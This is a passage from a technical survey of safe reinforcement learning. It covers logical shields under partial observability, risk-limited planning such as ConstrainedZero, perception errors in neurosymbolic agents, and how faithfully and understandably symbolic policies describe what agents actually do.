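| Row B | flat ground | slope | pit? | exit |

There is a pit in either A3 or B3, but the rover does not know which. On the slope it can only continue east. In column 1 it can also change rows, or use a camera that shows where the pit is.

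If the rover is at A2 and the pit could be in either row, its only available move may end in the pit. A2 itself is harmless, but the shield has to keep the rover out of this situation, so it forbids driving east from A1 and, for the same reason, from B1. At first, the rover may only change rows or use the camera. Once the camera shows the pit in A3, the shield permits driving east in row B but still forbids it in row A.

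Checking the possible states one at a time isn't enough. If the pit is in A3, row B is safe, and if it is in B3, row A is safe, so each state has a safe route but no single route is safe in both. Relying on the most likely state isn't enough either. If the pit is in B3 with a probability of 90%, a shield that assumed it was there would let the rover drive along row A, and one time in ten the rover would fall in.

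The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) therefore tracks the set of all states that are still possible. After each action, it computes every state that could follow from one in the set, then discards those that could not have produced the new observation. This requires knowing which transitions can happen, but not how probable they are. Whether some policy can satisfy the safety rule with certainty depends only on which states the agent could be in, not on how likely each one is.

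The guarantee is therefore less sensitive to errors in the model than an exact risk computed by a model checker, which changes whenever a sensor's accuracy changes. If the rule only forbids bad states, the model can include extra transitions as long as it includes all the real ones. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is clear.) If the agent must also reach a goal with certainty, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, and the agent must keep trying all the permitted actions.

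The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. Even so, Carr and colleagues built shields for six tasks, with between 37 and about 6,000 states, in 2 to 167 seconds. They then trained neural policies with and without the shields. The table shows how many of the 5,000 training episodes contained a violation, averaged over the six tasks, for a basic training method called REINFORCE.

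| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The agents that trained while the shield faded out had learned to avoid most unsafe actions, but safety was guaranteed only while the shield was active. Telling the agent which states were possible did not replace the shield. In a task called Obstacle, an agent without a shield was unsure of its position in a maze with traps. Its network assigned a value of 784 to moving south and 733 to moving west. Moving south was much better from some of its possible positions but could lead to a trap from others, and the agent moved south and crashed.

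Shields can also speed up learning, because fewer episodes end early. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, the random agent reached the exit after about 47 steps.

### The price of certainty

Suppose the rover's camera is noisy and identifies the right row only 80% of the time. After ten independent readings that all place the pit in A3, the probability that it is in B3 is about one in a million. But B3 is still possible, so the set of possible states has not changed, and the shield still forbids driving east. The rover can never leave column 1, however many readings it takes, so the shield, which is a form of hard pruning, prunes every route to the exit.

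Carr and colleagues observed a milder version of this in a task called Refuel, where a rover with uncertain movements may run out of energy. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge whenever it might be stranded. Without the shield, agents often reached the goal in under 13 steps by taking the risk. They did better than the shielded agents in very short episodes, where the shielded agents ran out of time, but not in longer ones. In a task called Evade, the shield blocked some moves that would very rarely have led to a collision, and it hardly improved the agent's returns.

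A shield can instead accept a small risk. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute, for each action, the agent's highest possible probability of avoiding a violation over the next k steps. The shield blocks the action if this probability is too low. It calculates the probabilities while the agent is running and only for states the agent could soon reach, so it doesn't have to analyse every state in advance. The method assumes that the agent sees the state.

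If k is too small, a shield can allow a move that makes an accident unavoidable. Suppose the rover knows that the pit is in A3. A shield with k = 1 lets it drive from A1 onto the slope, where it can no longer avoid the pit, because no accident can happen within one step. A shield with k = 2 blocks the move. Small risks can also add up. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk of an accident at each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

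### Checking POMCP's decisions with rules

POMCP chooses each action by random simulation, so it sometimes chooses poorly. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) describes a way to find such choices in records of POMCP's runs. An expert writes a rule with blanks, and a solver fills in the numbers that make the rule agree with as many recorded decisions as possible. The method labels the decisions that still disagree with the rule as unexpected. ILASP, by contrast, also has to find the form of the rule.

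The method works well for Tiger, a standard test problem with two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and opening that door loses the agent 100 points. Behind the other is a prize of 10 points. The agent can listen before it opens a door, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. An expert might write the rule "open a door only if the probability that it is safe is at least x". This probability is 85% after one sound and 97% after two that agree. Suppose that in the records POMCP opens a door at 97% and nearly always listens again at 85%, but twice opens a door at 85%. The solver then places x between the two values, so the two early openings break the rule. They were mistakes, because opening a door at 85% changes the score by 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average.

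*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) uses the completed rules to block unexpected actions before the agent takes them. This significantly improved POMCP's performance on a standard test problem and one inspired by robotics. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) continues this work with attention to risk.

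A shield of this type is easy to read and doesn't require analysing the whole model, but its guarantee is weaker. The agent will not open a door below the threshold, but nobody has computed where the permitted actions lead. On the grid with the pit, an expert could easily write "never drive into a cell that may contain a pit" and forget the slope. The 2021 paper leaves rules about which states the agent can safely reach for future work. Its shield also restricts only the first action of each simulation, so the planner may choose an action because of a later action that the shield will block.

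Other shields for POMCP do look ahead. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) proposes four methods that keep POMCP from taking any action after which it could no longer be certain of reaching a goal and avoiding unsafe states. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) does the same for an agent that must not run out of a resource. These shields cannot simply take the possible states from POMCP's particles, because the particles can miss a dangerous one. With 1,000 particles, a state with a probability of 0.1% is missing 37% of the time.

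Later work deals with larger problems. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2024) gives probabilistic safety guarantees for an agent moving among as many as hundreds of others. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) is about how to build shields from smaller components.

### Keeping an estimated risk below a limit

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) extends BetaZero to control risk without logical rules. The user sets the highest acceptable probability of failure over a whole run, for example 1%. BetaZero's neural network already predicts a value and a probability for each action. In ConstrainedZero, it also predicts from the belief how likely the run is to fail, which it learns from whether earlier runs failed.

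The search combines the risk p of the next step with the predicted risk p′ of everything after it:

F = p + δ · (1 − p) · p′

The factor δ can reduce the weight of later risks. With δ = 1, p = 2% and p′ = 3%, F is 4.94%. This formula treats the two failures as independent, which is seldom true when both depend on the same hidden fact. But assuming independence can understate the total risk by at most p · p′, or 0.06 percentage points here, which matters much less than a wrong prediction of p′.

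The planner averages F over its simulations and chooses only among actions whose average is within a limit. In some beliefs, every action may exceed the user's target. Suppose the target is 1% and the estimates for three actions are 3%, 5% and 20%. The planner then raises its limit to at least 3%, so that at least one action remains. After each simulation, it also raises the limit by 0.99η if the latest estimate exceeded it and otherwise lowers it by 0.01η, where η is a small constant. The limit always stays between 3% and 20%.

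These adjustments come from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method by Gibbs and Candès that has a proof of convergence. But the proof doesn't show that the agent will fail in only 1% of runs. The rises and falls balance when one estimate in 100 exceeds the limit, even if the limit is far above 1%. In LightDark, larger values of η led to higher returns and more failures, so Moss and colleagues chose 0.00001. They concede that the planner may deviate from the desired level of safety despite the proof. The evidence that the planner meets its 1% target therefore comes from tests.

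The table shows what share of 100 test runs failed. For comparison, it includes a version trained with a fixed limit and one that searched without the networks.

| Task | Target | ConstrainedZero | Fixed limit | No networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Underground storage of CO₂ | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

ConstrainedZero came close to its target in every task, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a risk of 1%. At 95% confidence, the true risk could be as high as 3% if none of the 100 runs failed, and as high as 4.7% if one did.

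Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit led to many more failures because it takes no account of how the agent's actions turn out. Their formula suggests another reason. Every action above the limit scores zero, so when all the actions are above it, they tie and the planner no longer prefers the safest one.

A risk limit can let the rover cross the grid with the noisy camera, whereas the logical shield would keep it in column 1 forever. When the readings for one row outnumber those for the other by four, the probability of choosing the wrong row is 1/257, or about 0.4%, so a planner with accurate estimates and a 1% target could cross. However, the logical shield never lets the rover fall into the pit if the shield's model is right, while ConstrainedZero also depends on a neural network's estimate of the risk.

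### When the symbols are wrong

A shield can protect an agent only if its symbols describe the world correctly. In the Seaquest experiment, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator. A real submarine would have to get these values from its instruments. On the grid, if a program misreads a camera image and reports the pit in B3 when it is in A3, the shield will block the safe row and permit the dangerous one, even though its reasoning from that report is correct.

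Logical constraints can help to train neural networks to read symbols from images, but a network can satisfy all the constraints and still give its symbols the wrong meaning. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose that a rover's network has to recognise pits and mud. Its constraints are that a cell never contains both and that the rover can drive normally only where there is neither. Its only training labels are whether each attempt to drive succeeded. A network that calls every pit "mud" and all mud "pit" satisfies both constraints and predicts every attempt correctly. If someone later adds a rule that the rover may drive slowly through mud, the shield will let the rover drive slowly into a pit.

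Some constraints have an even simpler loophole. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) use known rules to train a network to recognise objects in simple games. One rule is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise walls, or by outputting that the agent is nowhere, so that the rule never applies. To prevent this, Andreoni and colleagues use the rule to correct only the network's output about the wall, not its output about the agent. Their networks recognised objects much more accurately than those of two comparison methods. But their method assumes complete rules, no random events and a fully visible world, and it closes only this loophole.

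In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train an agent to learn the symbols and the policy together. People supply the constraints and the conditions under which each action is allowed. A network assigns probabilities to the possible descriptions of an image, and a logical circuit sets the probability of every description that violates a constraint to zero. The agent learns from whether its actions led to violations, without labels for the individual symbols.

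One of their tasks is Visual Sudoku, where the agent sees pictures of digits. The constraints alone are not enough to distinguish a 1 from a 2, because a valid grid remains valid if all the 1s and 2s are swapped. Feedback on actions resolves this ambiguity. If the network classifies a 1 as a 2, it will predict that the agent can put another 1 next to it, and the resulting violation corrects the error. Feedback on driving cannot help in the same way in the example with pits and mud, because both symbols play the same role in the condition for driving.

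Across four tasks, this method learned faster than its competitors and substantially reduced violations during training. It can't guarantee zero violations, partly because the agent has to commit some to learn the symbols. The method also blocks actions based only on the most likely description of the image. If the network assigns a 60% chance to the pit being in A3 and a 40% chance to it being in B3, the method permits driving along row B. The problem gets worse with more symbols. If a description consists of ten independent symbols and the network is 90% sure of each, the most likely description has a probability of only 35%. Han and colleagues also report that the circuit can grow exponentially with the number of symbols and constraints, although the program has to build it only once.

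Another approach keeps the probabilities and lets the planner use them. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) trained a network to recognise relations between objects on a table, such as which block is on which. When the network is too unsure, the robot looks more closely or pushes an obstacle aside. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 94%, 90% and 88% of trials on three types of stacking task, with 50 trials of each. Gathering this extra information accounted for about 5 to 10 percentage points of the success rates.

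The symbols themselves were much less reliable. The network's F1 score on about 10,000 simulated scenes was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported relations that are true with the share of true relations that the network reports. For the relation "on", which matters most for stacking, the score was only 0.52. If the two shares are equal, nearly half of the reported "on" relations are false, and the network misses nearly half of the true ones. A robot can often recover from such an error by looking again, but by then a shield may have let a harmful action through.

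Wu and Yu also derive guarantees for their planner, but these depend on the network being calibrated. A network is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the relations to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. They checked calibration only on simulated scenes, and a network that is calibrated there may be overconfident with a real camera.

The problem remains with large pretrained models. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) uses models that process both images and text to describe a scene in symbols. It forces their output into a fixed format, so a model can state that a block is on the table but cannot use "on" without naming two objects. The format ensures that a statement makes sense, but the statement can still be false. The paper's problem definition gives each symbol a probability, but the implemented system treats every symbol as either true or false, and the paper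 leaves the probabilities to future work.

A logical shield could allow for misread symbols by treating each reading as a noisy observation. It would then have to treat every state that a misreading could hide as possible, and the rover would again be stuck in column 1. To let the rover cross, someone has to decide how much risk of a misreading is acceptable and measure how often misreadings occur, including how often the rover makes the same one when it looks twice.

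## Do people understand symbolic policies, and do the rules match what the agent does?

An operator who decides how much risk a rover may take needs to know how the rover will behave. Readable rules help only if people can work out what the rules imply and the rover acts in line with them. Either condition can fail even when a policy consists of rules.

### The case for symbols

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a leading advocate of models that are interpretable by construction. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) cites the argument that such models are safer for high-stakes decisions than a black box with an explanation added afterwards. The explanation is a second model, and it must differ from the black box somewhere, because a perfect readable copy could replace the black box. Users can't tell from the explanation where the two differ. This problem does not arise if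 the rules themselves choose the action.

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) think AI systems need symbols to communicate with people, who cannot do without them. For example, an operator who wants a rover to avoid slopes needs a word for slopes that the rover's program connects with the right places. They leave open whether AI systems also need symbols for their own reasoning.

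Rudin's argument supports a policy made of rules, whereas Kambhampati and colleagues ask only for a symbolic interface, so a network or a search could still choose the actions. The interface can misdescribe the system, which is the risk Rudin wants to avoid.

### When readable parts form an unreadable whole

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. He points out that following one decision can take much less effort than reading the whole model. A balanced decision tree with ten levels of tests contains 1,023 tests, but a person needs only ten to find the action for one state. To check whether the tree ever makes a car overtake near a crossing, the person might have to read all 1,024 leaves.

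Lipton concludes that neither rule systems nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, generally counts trees as transparent models, but it also calls a tree simulatable only if it is small enough for a person to manage.

Short rules can mislead too. In a decision list, a program goes through the rules in order and applies the first one whose condition holds. Suppose a rover has this list:

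1. If the battery is low, drive to the charger.
2. If the rock is probably valuable, sample it.
3. Otherwise, drive east.

The obvious reason for the rover to apply rule 2, that the rock is probably valuable, is not sufficient, because with a low battery the rover would have driven to the charger instead. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives a similar example and argues that even decision lists need a separate computation to identify which facts determined a decision.

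Decision trees tend to have the opposite fault and give too many reasons. Suppose a rover's tree first tests whether it is day or night, and then whether a rock is probably valuable. If the rock is probably valuable, the rover samples it at any hour. Otherwise it drives on by day and waits at night. The path to a daytime sample contains two conditions, although the second alone guarantees the action, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the rover samples only by day. According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), there is no limit to how redundant such paths can be.

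### What people can do with a readable policy

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva et al., 2019) reports an online study in which 15 people each received a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. All three were policies for cart pole, a task in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as significantly more interpretable and usable than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

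The comparison understated how hard the network is to follow, because Silva and colleagues had simplified its weights to make the arithmetic bearable. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up. However, the researchers based their conclusions on ratings and completion times, not on how many answers were right. Cart pole also has only four input numbers, so we can't tell from this study how well people cope with a larger policy.

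Qian and Zhao showed people a readable policy and selected states from Atari games, then asked them to infer the agent's action. The tests in their Ms. Pac-Man tree use unnamed numbers, so a high score on that tree would show that people can compare numbers with thresholds, but not that they understand why the agent chose a move.

*ReShap* (2026) describes a similar study with 50 people, who each completed four trials in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers measured how accurately and quickly participants answered, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. All the participants worked with the same tree, so the study cannot show whether trees are easier to follow than other policies. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so people could score perfectly and still be wrong about what the original network would do. The tree earned more reward than the network,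 so the two must act differently in some situations that matter.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a study that comes closer to testing understanding. Online participants watched a simulated car on a highway and used their own idea of how it behaves to predict its next actions from five options, including "none of the above". They completed the same prediction tasks with and without an explanation, which lets the researchers measure how much the explanation helped. The order of the two rounds matters because people may also improve through practice.

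Understanding should also help people to correct a policy. Baugh and colleagues built a network that people can edit as rules. Each unit in its first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a bias

β = max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|

where an input of 1 stands for "true" and −1 for "false". After training, a program replaces each weight with −6, 0 or 6. A unit with two weights of 6 then has a bias of 6 − 12 = −6. If both conditions hold, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, and if one fails, it is 0 − 6 = −6. A positive total means "true", so the unit computes a logical "and", which the program can write as a rule. If a person adds a third condition to the rule, the program gives it a weight of 6, and the bias becomes −12. The total is now positive only if all three conditions hold.

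Baugh and colleagues report that their networks perform about as well as black-box methods, but when the input is images, extra layers learn the symbols, and these symbols have no predefined names. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that people can edit its programs. To find out how useful this editing is, researchers would have to give people a faulty policy and measure how often they find the fault and repair it without causing another. This may be hard even for experts, since some published explanations of the learned rocksample rules misread them.

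### Measuring size instead of understanding

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers measure properties of the policy instead. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks. They used 15 types of policy, including linear formulas, small networks, and trees with 4 to 128 nodes. They measured the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

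Before measuring, they wrote out every policy as a plain sequence of Python instructions. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements even when their parameter counts differed greatly, because computing time depended mostly on the software that ran them. With it, trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by computing time. When measured by program size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as one would expect from Lipton's argument.

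Kohler and colleagues consider their measures valid partly because earlier user studies also found trees easier to understand than formulas. But agreement on this broad ranking doesn't show that halving a program's length makes it easier to understand. Size also doesn't reflect what the symbols mean. Replacing "distance to the nearest ghost" with "x12" throughout a program makes it shorter but harder to understand.

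Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measure a tree's interpretability by its number of leaves. They write that studies with people have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, but one of the two works they cite for this is a conceptual paper in which Lipton denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that user studies are still needed to validate their measure.

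### What a readable policy costs

The table compares the average reward of neural networks and decision trees on the same tasks. Higher values are better, so of two negative values, the one closer to zero is better. Silva and colleagues trained trees whose tests can be partly true, so that gradient descent could adjust them, and then converted the tests to yes-or-no ones. Ringer and Tokic fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to the choices of trained networks.

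| Task | Study | Network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | Silva and colleagues | 500 | 499.5 |
| Wildfire tracking with drones | Silva and colleagues | −86.7 | −36.4 |
| Lunar lander | Silva and colleagues | 87.7 | −88 |
| Lunar lander | Ringer and Tokic | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot | Ringer and Tokic | 355 | 355 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Ringer and Tokic | 8,898 | 5,023 |
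| Walking robot (Walker2d) | Ringer and Tokic | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In several tasks, using the tree did not worsen the result, and sometimes improved it. The wildfire tree only sends the drones north or west. This works in the simulation, where fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west, but a reader of the tree can see that the drones would not follow a fire spreading the other way.

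The walking and running robots lost about half their reward. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for these tasks, although a tree that size is already far too large for most people to read.

In lunar lander, where a program lands a spacecraft by firing its engines, Silva and colleagues' tree scored 97.9 before they converted its tests, so the conversion caused the loss. Ringer and Tokic's results on a version with continuous engine control suggest that a small tree can land well. Their program runs a tree, counts how often each branch is used, and removes the least-used branches. It then runs the tree again and restores branches if the reward has fallen too far. This cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4, still above the 200 points that usually count as solving the task. The rewards varied so much between runs that small differences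 between neighbouring tree sizes may be due to chance.

In Kohler and colleagues' tests, the type of policy that offered the best compromise varied by task. It was a tree for Pong and a small network for lunar lander. None of their small policies could play Seaquest well. The input for that game consists of 180 numbers even after a program has identified the objects on the screen. Kohler and colleagues also discuss a proof by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin that a small tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. They object that the proof doesn't show that people can understand these trees, since each test in a tree may combine several variables in a formula.

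In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and colleagues report that their readable programs for a car-racing game can drive more smoothly than neural policies and transfer more easily to new environments.

### How closely do the rules match the agent?

Rules can be easy to understand and still not match what the agent does. Researchers usually measure fidelity as the share of states in which the rules and the agent choose the same action. If the two agree on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, the probability that they agree throughout a 67-step run is 0.99⁶⁷, or about 51%. To match 95% of such runs, they would have to agree on about 99.92% of steps.

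Disagreements are rarely independent. If they came in blocks of ten steps, the same 99% agreement would leave about 93% of runs with no disagreement. The percentage of steps that agree is therefore a poor guide to the percentage of runs without disagreement, and it would be useful to report both.

If the rules act on their own, their mistakes can also lead to states not covered by their training examples. Silva and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to the recorded choices of their best cart-pole policy, and the tree scored 66 out of 500. Kohler and colleagues found that imitation worked better when the student policy acted during training, as in VIPER.

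Average agreement is also a poor measure of how well rules match the agent in rare situations. If a car brakes hard on one step in 200, the rule "never brake hard" agrees with it on 99.5% of steps. Pruning can create such a rule. Suppose a branch of a tree prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 runs and lose the agent 100 points. Removing the branch lowers the average reward by 0.1 points, and a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such accident. Ringer and Tokic know that some rarely used branches are crucial, but their safeguard works only if the loss shows up in the test runs.

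One remedy is to deliberately look for unusual situations. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to choose demonstrations that show more of an agent's behaviour, including in rarely visited states. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean how much of the behaviour the demonstrations cover, so its figures are not comparable with fidelity figures that measure the share of matching actions.

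Veronese (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, an outline of doctoral research on rules for planners and learning agents, writes that principled ways to measure how faithfully rules represent a neural policy are lacking. The outline proposes to measure agreement, coverage and consistency across states. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, develop several measures of this kind. The most important is the activation rate:

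activation rate of action a = (times the agent took a and the rules recommended it) / (times the agent took a)

Veronese and colleagues tested their approach on two simulated robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse and see only the cells around them. ILASP learned rules from the robots' behaviour, such as one that recommends moving forward if the robot carries nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. They call the rules human-readable and apparently meaningful. But the activation rate of the whole rule set was about 8% early in training and almost 30% at the end. They write that one can compute this overall rate by adding up the rates for individual actions, in which case the average per action would be even lower. Either way, the rules did not recommend most of the actions the robots took.

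The rate was much higher for loading and unloading shelves than for moving, and it stayed fairly high when the researchers applied the rules to robots in larger warehouses. Veronese and colleagues explain that movements are harder to capture because different sequences can have the same effect. Three left turns, for instance, equal one right turn. Another reason may be that none of the features gives the robot's heading. Unless "north" means "straight ahead", the rules don't indicate whether moving forward would bring the robot closer to a shelf.

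The activation rate can be misleadingly high, because rules that recommend every action at every step would score 100%. It does detect the failure of the rule "never brake hard", which scores 0% for hard braking despite its 99.5% agreement. A better test would detect both kinds of bad rules by reporting, for each action, both the activation rate and how often the agent takes the action when the rules recommend it.

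Another of their measures compares the actions that two rule sets recommend in the same state. The distance between the sets is the fraction of these actions that only one set recommends. If one set recommends checking a rock and the other recommends checking it or moving north, they share one of the two actions, so the distance is 0.5. In the experiments, this distance kept changing after the reward had levelled off, so a policy can change while its reward stays the same. Rules learned at one point in training may therefore not match what the agent does later.

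### Explaining a heuristic and explaining a decision

A planner's search chooses each action, so even rules that matched every earlier run may not explain the next action. When the rover was 65% sure of its rock, the 60% rule explains why the planner simulated sampling early and often, but not why the rover then checked the rock.

The rule may not explain the decision even when the search follows it. The planner might have chosen to sample anyway because sampling did much better in the simulations. An engineer could test this by running the search many times from the same belief, with and without the rule. If the planner nearly always samples in both cases, the rule at most saved time. If it samples only with the rule, the rule caused the choice, though this doesn't show which choice was better.

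A full explanation would include what the search found out about each action. Suppose the planner runs 1,000 simulations for this rover, and that no other rocks or exit rewards matter. Its record might look like this:

| First action | Recommended by the rule? | Simulations | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the rock | No | 820 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Sample the rock | Yes | 150 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
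| Drive on | No | 30 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who asks why the rover did not sample can now learn that sampling at once loses 10 points in 35% of the simulated futures, and that a check at the rock avoids this loss but takes one step. The answer should also include the rover's belief, because the 35% comes from that belief. If the belief is wrong, the operator needs to look at the sensor readings instead of the search.

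The record is weakest for actions that the search rarely tried. If the planner had simulated sampling only ten times, the average for sampling would have a standard error of about 3 points, almost as large as the gap between sampling and checking. A heuristic that steers the search away from an action therefore reduces the evidence about that action, and hard pruning leaves none. The heuristic also affects the averages by influencing the later actions in each simulation.

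At least one system draws its explanations from the search itself. According to Veronese and colleagues, An and colleagues (2024) built it for a Monte Carlo tree search that plans transportation services. Users without technical training can ask why the planner chose an action, why it did not choose another, or what else might happen. The system translates each question into computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures, such as that a passenger arrives late in every simulated future that begins with a certain route. A program then checks the statement against the search tree and fills in a prepared sentence with the answer. The answer is true of the simulated futures, which may leave out something that happens on a real road.

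A study could compare how well readable rules and search records help people predict the planner's next action. One group would receive the heuristic's rules, another would receive search records from earlier decisions, and a third would receive neither. The study should include enough beliefs at which the search overrides the rules, because people who know only the rules could do worse there than the third group.
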